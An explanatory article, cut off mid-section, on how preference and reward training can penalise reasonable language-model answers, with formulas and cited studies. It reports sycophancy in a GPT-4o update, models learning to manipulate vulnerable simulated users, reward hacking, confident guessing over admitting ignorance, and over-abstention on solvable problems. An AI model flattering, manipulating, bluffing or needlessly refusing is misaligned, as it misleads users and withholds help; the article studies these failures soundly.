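# The risks of training a language model against reasonable behaviour

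## What does it mean to discourage an answer that was not clearly unreasonable?

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, shape them partly by marking some of their answers as bad. A negative training signal is any part of training that lowers the probability of an output, such as a "rejected" label or a below-average reward. Few people object to penalising abusive or plainly false answers, but raters and automatic graders also mark down reasonable behaviour, meaning behaviour that a thoughtful person could defend in the situation, even if another answer is better. Training against it can also make similar reasonable behaviour less likely, even though nobody meant to penalise that behaviour. Such a decrease is called a collateral loss.

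### Answers as probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

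$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{k=1}^{|y|}\pi_\theta(y_k\mid x,\,y_{<k})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $y_k$ its $k$-th token, $y_{<k}$ the tokens before it, $|y|$ the number of tokens, and $\theta$ the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt add up to one, so when training lowers the probability of one answer, it raises the total probability of the others.

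Pre-training sets these probabilities by having the model predict the next token across trillions of tokens from the web, books and code. Lambert calls the result a glorified autocomplete in *Lecture 1* of a 2026 course on post-training. Later training moves the probabilities towards what the developers want. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of example answers that somebody has written. Training on comparisons and rewards comes next, and it lowers the probability of some answers as well as raising that of others.

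Penalising an answer gives a model less guidance than demonstrating one, because a penalty doesn't specify what the model should do instead. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, use "negative learning" for lowering the likelihood of selected outputs, and they note that its basic objective has no lower bound and specifies no target.

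### A plant, and two words that are easy to confuse

Suppose a user asks whether to repot a plant and doesn't name the plant. The model has four things it might do, with these (invented) probabilities:

| What the model does | Probability |
|---|---|
| Asks which plant it is | 0.40 |
| Answers plainly | 0.35 |
| Answers while stating its uncertainty | 0.20 |
| Declines to answer | 0.05 |

Each row covers many wordings of the same reply, since any single sentence has a tiny probability. The raters in this example want speed, so they see the clarifying question as a delay and reject it in favour of the plain answer. They have a point, because most houseplants tolerate the same care, but the question is also reasonable because an orchid and a cactus need different pots and soil.

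An output is plausible, in the sense used here, if the model already gives it appreciable probability, whether or not it is good. Calling an output reasonable is a judgement about the situation. The question back is both plausible and reasonable. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of an output that is plausible but wrong. A model should know about a misconception that half of all people hold, but nobody wants it to assert the misconception half the time. An output can also be reasonable but implausible. Advice to slide the plant out of its pot and look at the roots is sound, but a model might almost never give it. The distinction matters because an answer's existing probability affects what a penalty does to the model, while whether the change is a loss depends on whether the answer was reasonable.

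Reasonableness can also depend on how often the model does something. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a model for clinical counselling and found that the share of replies beginning with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. This opening is harmless in a single reply but not as a habit. Raters who reject a reply that asks the user a question may likewise be objecting to a model that asks too often, but a label on a single answer can't record that objection.

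### Three ways down

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, is the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced. Its data are preference pairs: two answers to one prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. For the plant, the plain answer is chosen and the question rejected. Training minimises this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma(\beta m)\big],\qquad m=\log\frac{p_w}{q_w}-\log\frac{p_l}{q_l}$$

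$\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of pairs and $\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}$ the average over it. The model in training gives probability $p_w$ to the chosen answer $y_w$ (the winner) and $p_l$ to the rejected answer $y_l$ (the loser). The reference model, usually a frozen copy from before this stage, gives the same two answers probabilities $q_w$ and $q_l$. Each logarithm measures how much training has changed the probability of one answer, and the margin $m$ is the difference between the two logarithms. $\beta$ controls how close the model stays to the reference. The logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the scaled margin into an estimated probability that a rater would pick the chosen answer. The loss is small when that probability is close to 1.

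The gradient, the direction in which a training step moves the parameters, has one part that raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and another, the negative training signal, that lowers that of the rejected answer. The same weight multiplies both parts. It is one half at the start, when the model still matches its reference, and shrinks as the margin between the two answers widens. Halving the rejected answer's probability widens the margin as much as doubling the chosen answer's, but halving can continue indefinitely, while no probability can rise above one. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) argues that, because of this curvature of the logarithm, the rejected answer may come to dominate the optimisation.

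The loss constrains only the margin between the chosen and rejected answers. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) lists three outcomes compatible with it: the chosen answer's probability rises and the rejected answer's falls, both rise but the chosen answer's rises more, or both fall but the rejected answer's falls faster. So labelling an answer "rejected" pushes its probability down but doesn't guarantee that it will fall.

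A low score from a reward model can also make an answer less likely. A reward model is a second network, with parameters $\phi$, trained on human or AI judgements to give each answer a score $r_\phi(x,y)$. It learns from the same sort of pairs, by minimising $-\log\sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l))$. During reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts their probabilities. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm in the original recipe for this kind of training, a further network estimates the reward to expect, and an answer that scores below the estimate loses probability. A separate penalty discourages drift from the reference model. If the raters who rejected the question about the plant lead the reward model to give low scores to clarifying questions in general, it will do so even on prompts that no rater judged.

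Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, drops the estimating network. *DeepSeekMath*, the 2024 paper that introduced it, *DeepSeekMath* (2024), had the model write 64 answers to each question and compared each with the rest of its group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, $\bar r$ is the average reward in its group, $s$ is the standard deviation of those rewards (a measure of their spread), and $A_i$ is the answer's advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. In the basic version, every token of an answer receives the same advantage, so when the advantage is negative, a sound opening becomes less likely along with the mistake that follows it. The rewards can come from a reward model or from a program that checks the result, such as unit tests for code.

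These methods also differ in whose answers they penalise. Training is on-policy when the answers come from the current model and off-policy when they come from elsewhere. PPO and GRPO sample new answers throughout training. DPO usually runs on a fixed dataset, which may hold the model's own earlier answers or those of very different models. In the off-policy data that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues used to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, weaker models had written about 80% of the *winning* answers. On-policy training mostly penalises plausible outputs, because those are what the model produces. In a group of 64 answers about the plant, for example, some 26 would ask which plant it is and perhaps three would decline. Off-policy training may penalise answers the model would hardly ever have written.

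The role of the downward push on an answer's probability seems to vary with the training method. Wang and colleagues tracked modestly sized models through training and found that in off-policy DPO the push acted early on as a regulariser, restraining the rest of the learning. In PPO and GRPO it worked against the upward push on favoured answers, in a way consistent with keeping the model exploring. A negative signal therefore isn't automatically harmful, and removing it has drawbacks too.

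DPO is no longer the main tool for training frontier models. In *Lecture 6*, Lambert says it can produce a good model but not the best one, and he lists Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3, both from late 2025, among the models that still used it.

### How "worse than" becomes "less of this"

Developers collect comparisons because people compare two answers more reliably than they grade one. Some interfaces also record how much better one answer is than the other. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert describes the eight-point scale used for early versions of Claude, which had no option for a tie. Lambert adds that almost everyone reduces such judgements to chosen and rejected before training.

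A label that records only which answer was preferred carries little information. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* that the same label could describe two good answers, two poor ones, or one of each. Training a model to widen the gap in probability between the answers makes sense only when one is good and the other poor. The model should imitate both answers if they are good and forget both if they are poor, but the label doesn't show which case applies.

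*Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two good answers that a judge scores 9 and 8 out of 10. The dataset keeps only their order. The model that best fits this single pair gives the 9 a probability of one and the 8 a probability of zero, because the loss, $-\log\sigma(z)$, keeps falling as the margin $z$ grows. Real training runs end long before that point, and the reference model slows the change, but training still pushes the probability of the 8 towards zero.

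Collecting more labels for each pair helps less than one might hope. If many raters judge the same pair and 60% prefer the first answer, the loss now has a minimum, where $\beta$ times the margin equals $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a common setting, the margin is about 4.1, so the odds of the first answer against the second have grown 58-fold relative to the reference model. The model will now rarely give the second answer, even though 40% of raters preferred it.

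In NVIDIA's training data, some rejected answers were only slightly worse than the chosen one, while others were much worse. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) attributes the needless "unlearning" of high-quality answers to DPO not accounting for the size of that gap.

PPO-style training only partly avoids this difficulty. Zhang and colleagues argue that it escapes because the reward values themselves, which look like scores on an absolute scale, enter the optimisation. But a reward model that learns from comparisons has no fixed zero. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. GRPO removes the scale as well. *GRRM* (2026), a paper on machine translation, stresses that under GRPO an answer gains probability only if it beats its group's average.

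If four answers get rewards of 9, 9, 9 and 8, the mean is 8.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the 8 gets an advantage of −1.73. If the last reward were 0, the mean would fall to 6.75 and the standard deviation would rise to 3.90, so the 0 would also get −1.73. A very good answer among slightly better ones therefore receives the same advantage as a worthless answer. Baldo and colleagues don't divide by the standard deviation, which makes the two advantages −0.75 and −6.75. The 8 is still discouraged, but much less strongly.

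Adding a small term to the reward can cause training to discourage correct answers. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) considers a group in which 15 of 16 answers are correct and the developers have added a penalty for length. Advantages within a group sum to zero, so correct answers that are longer than average can receive negative advantages.

Optimisation is meant to replace an answer scored 8 with one scored 9, and for a single prompt it is fair to make the 8 less likely because the user gets a better answer. But this assumes that the ranking holds for everyone who will send the prompt, and that the training affects only that prompt. The same parameters produce the model's answers to every other prompt, so discouraging the 8 could also change its response to a prompt about a medicine, where it does need to ask a question first.

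### What a reasonable rejected answer looks like

The simplest case is discouraging an answer because it was second best. In Lambert's example, a rater compares the answer "Paris." with a longer one that adds a date and the Eiffel Tower, and prefers the longer one. The short answer is correct, and many users would prefer it.

A defensible minority view is rejected because of who happened to judge it. Zhang and colleagues note that a dataset holds only a sample of people's preferences, so the rejected answer may even be the one most people would have picked.

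A near miss is mostly right, but the rater or checker marks it wrong as a whole. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues include one in their paper. A user supplies a table of five restaurants and asks how relevant the example "a restaurant in Paris" is to it. The model counts two Parisian restaurants in one line, correctly counts three in the next, and concludes that the example is highly relevant. The corrected version, which becomes the chosen answer, fixes the count and reaches the same conclusion. The rejected label still applies to the entire original answer, including that conclusion.

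Finally, an answer can be right in general but wrong for a particular prompt. Lambert describes pairs of answers that developers build automatically. For example, they ask for a description of the ocean in lowercase letters only and reject an answer with ordinary capitals. The rejection is correct, but it would be a problem if the model learned to avoid capitals when nobody had asked it to.

Asking which plant the user has can fall under several of these headings. A rater in a hurry would consider it second best. If four in ten raters would have welcomed the question, it is a minority view. If the user had already said the plant was a fern, asking would have been a good habit in the wrong place.

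## How do reasonable answers come to be marked as bad?

Labels that mark an answer as bad come from paid raters who compare answers, users who press a thumbs-down button, and programs that check answers against a key. Paid raters often disagree about which of two answers is better, and the dataset then records one as rejected even though some raters preferred it. Users mark down answers they didn't want to hear. Most of these programs give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer.

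### Raters who disagree

Publishers of preference data usually release one combined label for each pair of answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the separate judgements behind two such datasets for *Diverging Preferences*. In MultiPref, four raters judged each of about 10,000 pairs, choosing one answer or a tie and noting whether any preference was slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five raters scored each answer from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a pair as contested when raters disagreed about which answer was better, unless everybody had seen a tie or only a slight difference. They found that 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs were contested. The original public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out the pairs with high disagreement, so people who download it wouldn't see how often raters disagreed.

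The researchers then sorted contested pairs by hand into ten causes. A pair can have several causes, so the columns below add up to more than 100%. The shares are rough because the researchers used only 100 pairs from each dataset to develop the categories and 50 more to test them.

| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt has more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
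| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Errors play a part in a minority of the pairs that raters disagree about. Differences in taste or in how raters read the prompt are more common. One user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and the raters split between an answer of 356 words and one of 53. Another user asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server. One answer described the server's strengths, while the other printed a command prompt for the user to type at. A thoughtful person could defend all four answers, but one answer in each preference pair has to be marked as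 rejected.

These rejections would do little harm if a reward model learned to give both answers in a contested pair similar scores. To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on each dataset, starting from the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and measured the gap between the two scores on 500 held-out pairs. For a model trained on HelpSteer2's combined scores, the average gap was 1.57 when the raters agreed and 1.22 when they disagreed. When some raters strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other, the gap was 1.34, nearly as large as when they agreed. Even pairs that most raters called ties had an average gap of 0.86.

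A developer can't find the contested pairs by looking for small gaps, either. Given one contested pair and one uncontested pair, choosing the one with the smaller gap picked out the contested pair only 40% to 49% of the time, depending on the reward model. Chance alone would give 50%. With reward models that predicted both the average opinion and its spread, the success rate was 55% to 65%, which is better but far from reliable.

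Many developers now use a language model in place of a human rater. The judge model in this study named a winner about as often when human raters disagreed (74% of the contested MultiPref pairs) as when they agreed (73%). Where raters had split over an answer that complied and one that refused, the judge favoured the one that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. On prompts with too little information, it gave answers that covered several readings an average of 8.5 out of 10 and answers that asked for clarification 6.9. Asking which plant the user has would therefore be at a disadvantage with this judge as well as with hurried raters. The researchers found the same tendency in WildBench, a benchmark that uses a model as its judge, where a clarifying question lost in five of only six cases among the most divisive prompts.

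More recent papers differ over whether such disagreement is error. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) treats it as noise, and estimates that 39% of the 321,600 samples in HH-RLHF, a dataset Anthropic published in 2022, have unreliable labels. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) proposes estimating each rater's reliability and a "ground-truth" label for each pair, and reports better models as a result. Estimating reliability makes sense for careless raters, but a rater who consistently prefers short answers in a pool that prefers long ones could also look unreliable. Giving that rater less weight would strengthen the penalty on short answers.

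Some of the disagreement is noise, since raters also disagree with themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compares the scores that one person gave on pairs of similar prompts. In PRISM, a dataset with raters from 75 countries, the median rater's scores differed by 15 points or more on over half of these pairs. Some of those differences may be justified because the prompts weren't identical, but probably not all.

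Raters can agree on a label and still be wrong. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that people who work under the same conditions may share the same bias. If everyone judges answers at the end of a long shift, they may all mark down a reasonable answer because it takes effort to read, and checking whether they agree won't reveal the mistake.

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked raters whether each answer was acceptable, not which was best. Twenty Malaysian participants judged three answers to each of 107 prompts, with three people per prompt. On 79% of the prompts, at least two of the three answers were acceptable to a majority. For example, the year of Malaysia's independence is 1957 for the Federation of Malaya but 1963 for Malaysia as a whole. The answers in the third position were acceptable to a majority on 73 prompts but came top on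 only 14, so keeping only the top answer would usually have discarded them.

The researchers interpret this as evidence of distinct cultural frames, but the headline number alone can't establish that. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers, and if ratings were random and independent at that rate, about 81% of prompts would have two or more acceptable answers. The researchers also chose prompts likely to divide people. The study does show how easily a forced choice with no option for a tie can turn an acceptable answer into a rejected one.

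### Users who dislike an honest answer

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether a business plan is sound. The chatbot replies that the revenue forecast assumes more customers than the town has residents, and the user presses thumbs-down. The click doesn't show whether the answer was rude, too long or just disappointing. A reward model trained on millions of clicks picks up whatever features of an answer predict a thumbs-down, including criticism if users press the button more often after receiving it. During reinforcement learning, a frank answer then scores below other answers to the same prompt. Frank answers become less likely as a result, even for users who would have welcomed them, although no one at the company decided to discourage honesty.

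The best-known case in which reasonable answers may have been marked as bad is an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives both facts and suspicions about the episode.

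OpenAI had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, and its tests before launch mostly looked good. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later said this was the wrong decision.

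OpenAI only suspected that the thumbs signal had contributed to the sycophancy. It had also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and its "early assessment" was that changes which had looked beneficial individually may have made the model sycophantic in combination. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable answers. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither post describes a training run with only the thumbs signal removed, so the size of its contribution is unknown. OpenAI also defended the signal in general, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

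A small bias in feedback can produce a large change in behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

$$\pi_\alpha(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\alpha\, r(x,y)}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $r$ is the reward, and $\alpha$ measures how hard training pushes towards reward. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting model goes along with it in a share $s$ of its answers and corrects it in the rest. For small $\alpha$, that share changes by about

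$$\alpha\,s(1-s)\,(\bar r_{\text{agree}}-\bar r_{\text{correct}})$$

where the two $\bar r$ terms are the average rewards of agreeing answers and of corrections. The direction depends only on which average is higher. To take invented numbers, let the model agree 30% of the time at first, and let every agreeing answer score half a point more than every correction. With $\alpha=1$, agreement rises to 41%. With $\alpha=4$ it rises to 76%, although the bias in the reward is the same as before.

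The factor $s(1-s)$ is largest when the model is equally likely to agree with the user or correct them, and close to zero when it almost always corrects them. Biased feedback therefore suppresses candour most on questions where both responses were about equally likely. In experiments with several models and datasets, Shapira and colleagues also found that reward gaps in favour of agreement were common and caused behaviour to drift in every configuration they tried.

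Other researchers have found such gaps in reward models that developers use. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on questions to which the user adds "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong option. On multiple-choice versions of school maths problems where a model had scored the right answer higher, adding the guess made it score the wrong option higher in 25% of cases for the best model and 87% for the worst.

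Users also rarely react to answers, so developers have to decide how to treat answers that get no reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model at Meta to predict whether a user would give an answer a heart, which happens to about 0.1% of messages. They labelled every answer without a heart as 0. A correct reply about train times would usually become a negative example, because few people give a heart to that kind of answer.

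This reward model sometimes penalised valid refusals. Filtering the training data with a safety classifier barely helped, so the team left the data unfiltered and relied on a separate safety reward to compensate. Giving the heart signal a weight of 0.1 in training raised hearts by 9.7% in a live test, and a weight of 0.3 raised them by 28%. Helpfulness and safety scores fell at both weights, and helpfulness fell further at the higher one. The model also became bubblier, and under heavy optimisation it ended messages with "Bye! Sending Love!". In an earlier experiment with simulated users, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) found that models learned to identify and manipulate vulnerable users even when these were only 2% of the total.

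Users also give feedback in their follow-up messages, and this can penalise an answer that had nothing wrong with it. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied two large collections of chatbot conversations. Their labelling scheme, adopted from earlier work, counts a follow-up such as "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as negative feedback on the plot, even if the user had not mentioned labels before. They report that rewarding praised answers and suppressing those that drew complaints can make a model worse. Some of the praise came from users whose improper requests the model had fulfilled.

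In the same study, refusals made up less than 3% of the sampled answers, and they were about as common before complaints as before praise. Most complaints were about answers in which the model had tried to help. These findings are a reason not to blame every problem on users who resent refusals.

People's taste for agreement also seems weaker than the GPT-4o episode might suggest. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) graded how far answers in three preference datasets validated what the user had said. The share of pairs in which raters preferred the more validating answer exceeded the share in which they preferred the less validating one by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two models, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has raters from five countries. Much of the effect came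 from cases where the user was right and the answer should have agreed.

The datasets differ most on claims that call for a correction. When a user made an invalid claim about morals or personal relations, the preference for validation was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment, where raters slightly preferred the less validating answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the rating procedure partly explains this difference, because an Arena voter picks a favourite, while a rater in a study of values may judge more carefully. A thumbs-down click is more like an Arena vote. The researchers also warn that when a dataset contains many valid claims, raters can have good reasons to reward agreement, but a model trained on their ratings can still learn that agreement is rewarded in general.

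### Scoring that treats "I don't know" as an error

Automatic checkers don't depend on the whims of raters and users, but their rules can also penalise reasonable answers. A checker that tests only the final result fails a long derivation for one slip, and it usually gives no credit for saying "I don't know" or declining to guess.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs $\lambda$ points, and an abstention earns $a$. If the model's best guess is right with probability $p$, guessing earns $p-\lambda(1-p)$ on average. It beats abstaining when

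$$p>\frac{a+\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

Under plain right/wrong scoring, both $\lambda$ and $a$ are zero, so guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever $p$ is above zero. For example, guessing a stranger's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores better on average than admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, guessing scores better only above 50% confidence. A 3-point penalty raises the threshold to 75%, and a 9-point penalty raises it to 90%.

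Hallucinations, which are falsehoods that a model states confidently, first arise in pre-training for statistical reasons. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that they persist after training meant to stop them because of the tests developers use to compare models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its instructions, an abstention might still score lower than a fair answer that contained a hallucination.

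Their remedy is to print the threshold in each question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, because a mistake costs $t/(1-t)$ points and "I don't know" costs nothing. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but its own formula gives 3.)

A benchmark's scoring rule affects a model only through its developers' choices, but the same rule affects the model directly when it serves as the reward in reinforcement learning. Suppose a model trained with GRPO writes eight answers to a hard question: one correct guess, four wrong guesses and three abstentions. If a correct answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, the average reward is 0.125. Each abstention then has an advantage of −0.125 (before any division by the standard deviation), while the five guesses average +0.075. Training therefore discourages abstaining and encourages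 guessing, although four of the five guesses were wrong. If each wrong answer instead scores −1, the average reward falls to −0.375. Each abstention then has an advantage of +0.375 and the guesses average −0.225, so training encourages abstaining and discourages guessing.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters with PPO on competition maths, giving 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. They then tested the models on unanswerable questions, telling them to write "I don't know" if they didn't know. All four abstained less often than before training. On one set of maths problems that lacked necessary information, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained 30% of the time before training and 8% afterwards. The other three models abstained at most 1% of the time after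 training.

To fix this, the researchers replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, where a model earned the point only by abstaining. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's abstention rate on the same test rose to 85%. Two of the other models reached about 80%, but the smallest reached only 4% and needed a larger share of unanswerable problems. Accuracy on solvable problems mostly fell by a few points. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it fell from 90% to 85% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 57% to 50% on a set of competition problems.

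This remedy deals with flawed questions more than with ignorance. When the model can't solve a solvable problem, abstaining still earns the same reward as a wrong answer. The models also became more cautious on factual questions, where Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained 99% of the time, but that test contained only unanswerable questions, so it doesn't show whether the model had also stopped answering factual questions that it could answer. The new training problems also introduced some bad labels. A language model had made these problems by altering solvable ones, and a manual check found that about 13% of its alterations were faulty. When a faulty alteration left a problem solvable, a model that solved it earned no reward.

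In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) changed the score for abstention. They trained two models with GRPO on factual questions, using two versions of the reward. Both versions gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, but an abstention scored −1 in the first and 0 in the second. The table shows average results on four sets of questions, which the models answered without looking anything up.

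| Model and training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, abstention scores −1 | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, abstention scores 0 | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, abstention scores −1 | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, abstention scores 0 | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

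When abstention was scored as an error, Llama and Qwen both almost stopped abstaining. Their accuracy rose by four to six points, but their share of wrong answers rose by nine to ten. When abstention was scored as zero, wrong answers fell by more than half, while accuracy fell by about one point for Llama and four for Qwen.

The Llama model seems to have learned when to abstain, not just to abstain more. On one benchmark, this time with retrieved documents, it abstained on 24% of all questions but on 84.5% of a hard subset that almost no method could answer. For comparison, the researchers tried an older method that uses supervised fine-tuning to teach a model to say "I don't know" to questions it has failed. The resulting model abstained on 91% of the problems in GSM8K, where the original model had solved 83% of the problems.

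Wei and colleagues also varied the credit for abstaining, and the results follow the formula. With a wrong answer costing 1 point, credits of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 put the threshold for answering at 25%, 50% and 75% confidence. As the credit rose, the Llama model abstained on 15%, 24% and 34% of questions. Its wrong answers fell from 27% to 19% to 16%, and its correct answers from 58% to 57% to 51%. They recommend a credit of zero because it gives the best "truthfulness", but this measure is correct answers minus wrong ones, so it gives abstentions no credit, just as the recommended reward does. For a user who values an abstention at half a correct answer, the credit of 0.5 gives the best result. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that moderate credit reduces wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly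 in larger models.

A reward that encourages a model to abstain on unanswerable questions can also penalise it more harshly for abstaining on solvable ones. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a reward that gives 0.3 for abstaining on an unanswerable question and a full point if the model also explains correctly what is missing. To prevent underconfidence, the reward gives −1 for "I don't know" on a solvable question, while a wrong answer scores 0. A model that recognises a question as solvable but can't solve it therefore scores better by inventing an answer than by saying "I don't know", and by a wider margin than under right/wrong scoring.

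Training can also fail to teach the threshold. The formula applies to each question separately, so a model should answer what it knows and abstain on the rest. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, where 70.1% of its answers were correct at the start. If wrong answers score nothing, such a model scores the same by answering everything as by abstaining on everything when an abstention is worth 0.701 of a correct answer. When abstaining scored less than that, no run collapsed, meaning that none ended with the model answering at most 20% of the test problems. When abstaining scored high enough, every run collapsed. A collapsed model must be declining many problems that it could have solved, since about 70% of its answers had been correct. The training seems to have changed the model's overall willingness to answer based on its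 average accuracy, instead of teaching it to distinguish the problems it could solve from those it couldn't.

A model that abstains on everything may also be unable to recover. If all the sampled answers to a question are "I don't know", they earn the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the question provides no signal for changing the model. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses this kind of collapse and presents it as a caveat to the proposal by Kalai and colleagues.

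Stating the threshold in the prompt doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reviews several attempts. In one, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%, which was far too cautious. In another, researchers included the threshold during reinforcement learning, but this hardly changed the model's decisions. The wording of the option to abstain often mattered more than the size of the penalty. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports more success with a training method designed for this, which lets a user set the target and largely preserves the model's other abilities.

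## Where does the probability go when a plausible answer is pushed down?

When a penalty makes one answer less likely, most of the lost probability tends to go to the answer that was already most likely. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) calls this the squeezing effect. How much harm it does depends on how common the penalised answer still is. Penalising a common answer can make every alternative more likely, whereas penalising a rare one can also take probability from moderately likely answers that nobody has judged.

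### One push on a softmax

A language model first computes a raw score, or logit, $z_i$ for each option $i$. A function called the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a training step of size $\eta$ lowers the log-probability of option $y$. Since $\log p_y=z_y-\log\sum_j e^{z_j}$, its derivative is $1-p_y$ with respect to its own logit and $-p_i$ with respect to any other logit. The step therefore changes the logits by

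$$\Delta z_y=-\eta\,(1-p_y),\qquad \Delta z_i=+\eta\,p_i\quad(i\neq y)$$

The penalised logit falls, and every other logit rises in proportion to its own probability. The others rise because the penalised answer's probability, $p_y$, is a fraction that can be shrunk by enlarging its denominator as well as by reducing its numerator. Ren's thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), explains that raising the logit of the most probable alternative enlarges the denominator fastest, so that logit rises the most.

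A higher logit doesn't guarantee a higher probability, because the other logits have risen too. For small changes, the appendix of *F-GRPO* (2026) gives the standard formula, $\Delta p_i\approx p_i\big(\Delta z_i-\sum_j p_j\Delta z_j\big)$. Putting in the changes above gives, for every option except the penalised one,

$$\Delta p_i\approx\eta\,p_i\,(p_i+p_y-C),\qquad C=\sum_j p_j^2$$

$C$ is the chance that two answers drawn from the model are the same, so it measures how concentrated the probabilities are. Another answer becomes more likely only if the sum of its probability and the penalised answer's probability is greater than $C$.

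$C$ can never exceed the highest single probability, so if the penalised answer is the most probable one, $p_y$ is at least $C$ and no other answer loses probability. If $p_y$ is close to zero, only answers with a probability above $C$ gain, and when one answer dominates, it may be the only one that gains. The changes to the other answers don't fade as $p_y$ approaches zero, so penalising an answer that the model would almost never give still shifts probability among all the others.

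### The plant again

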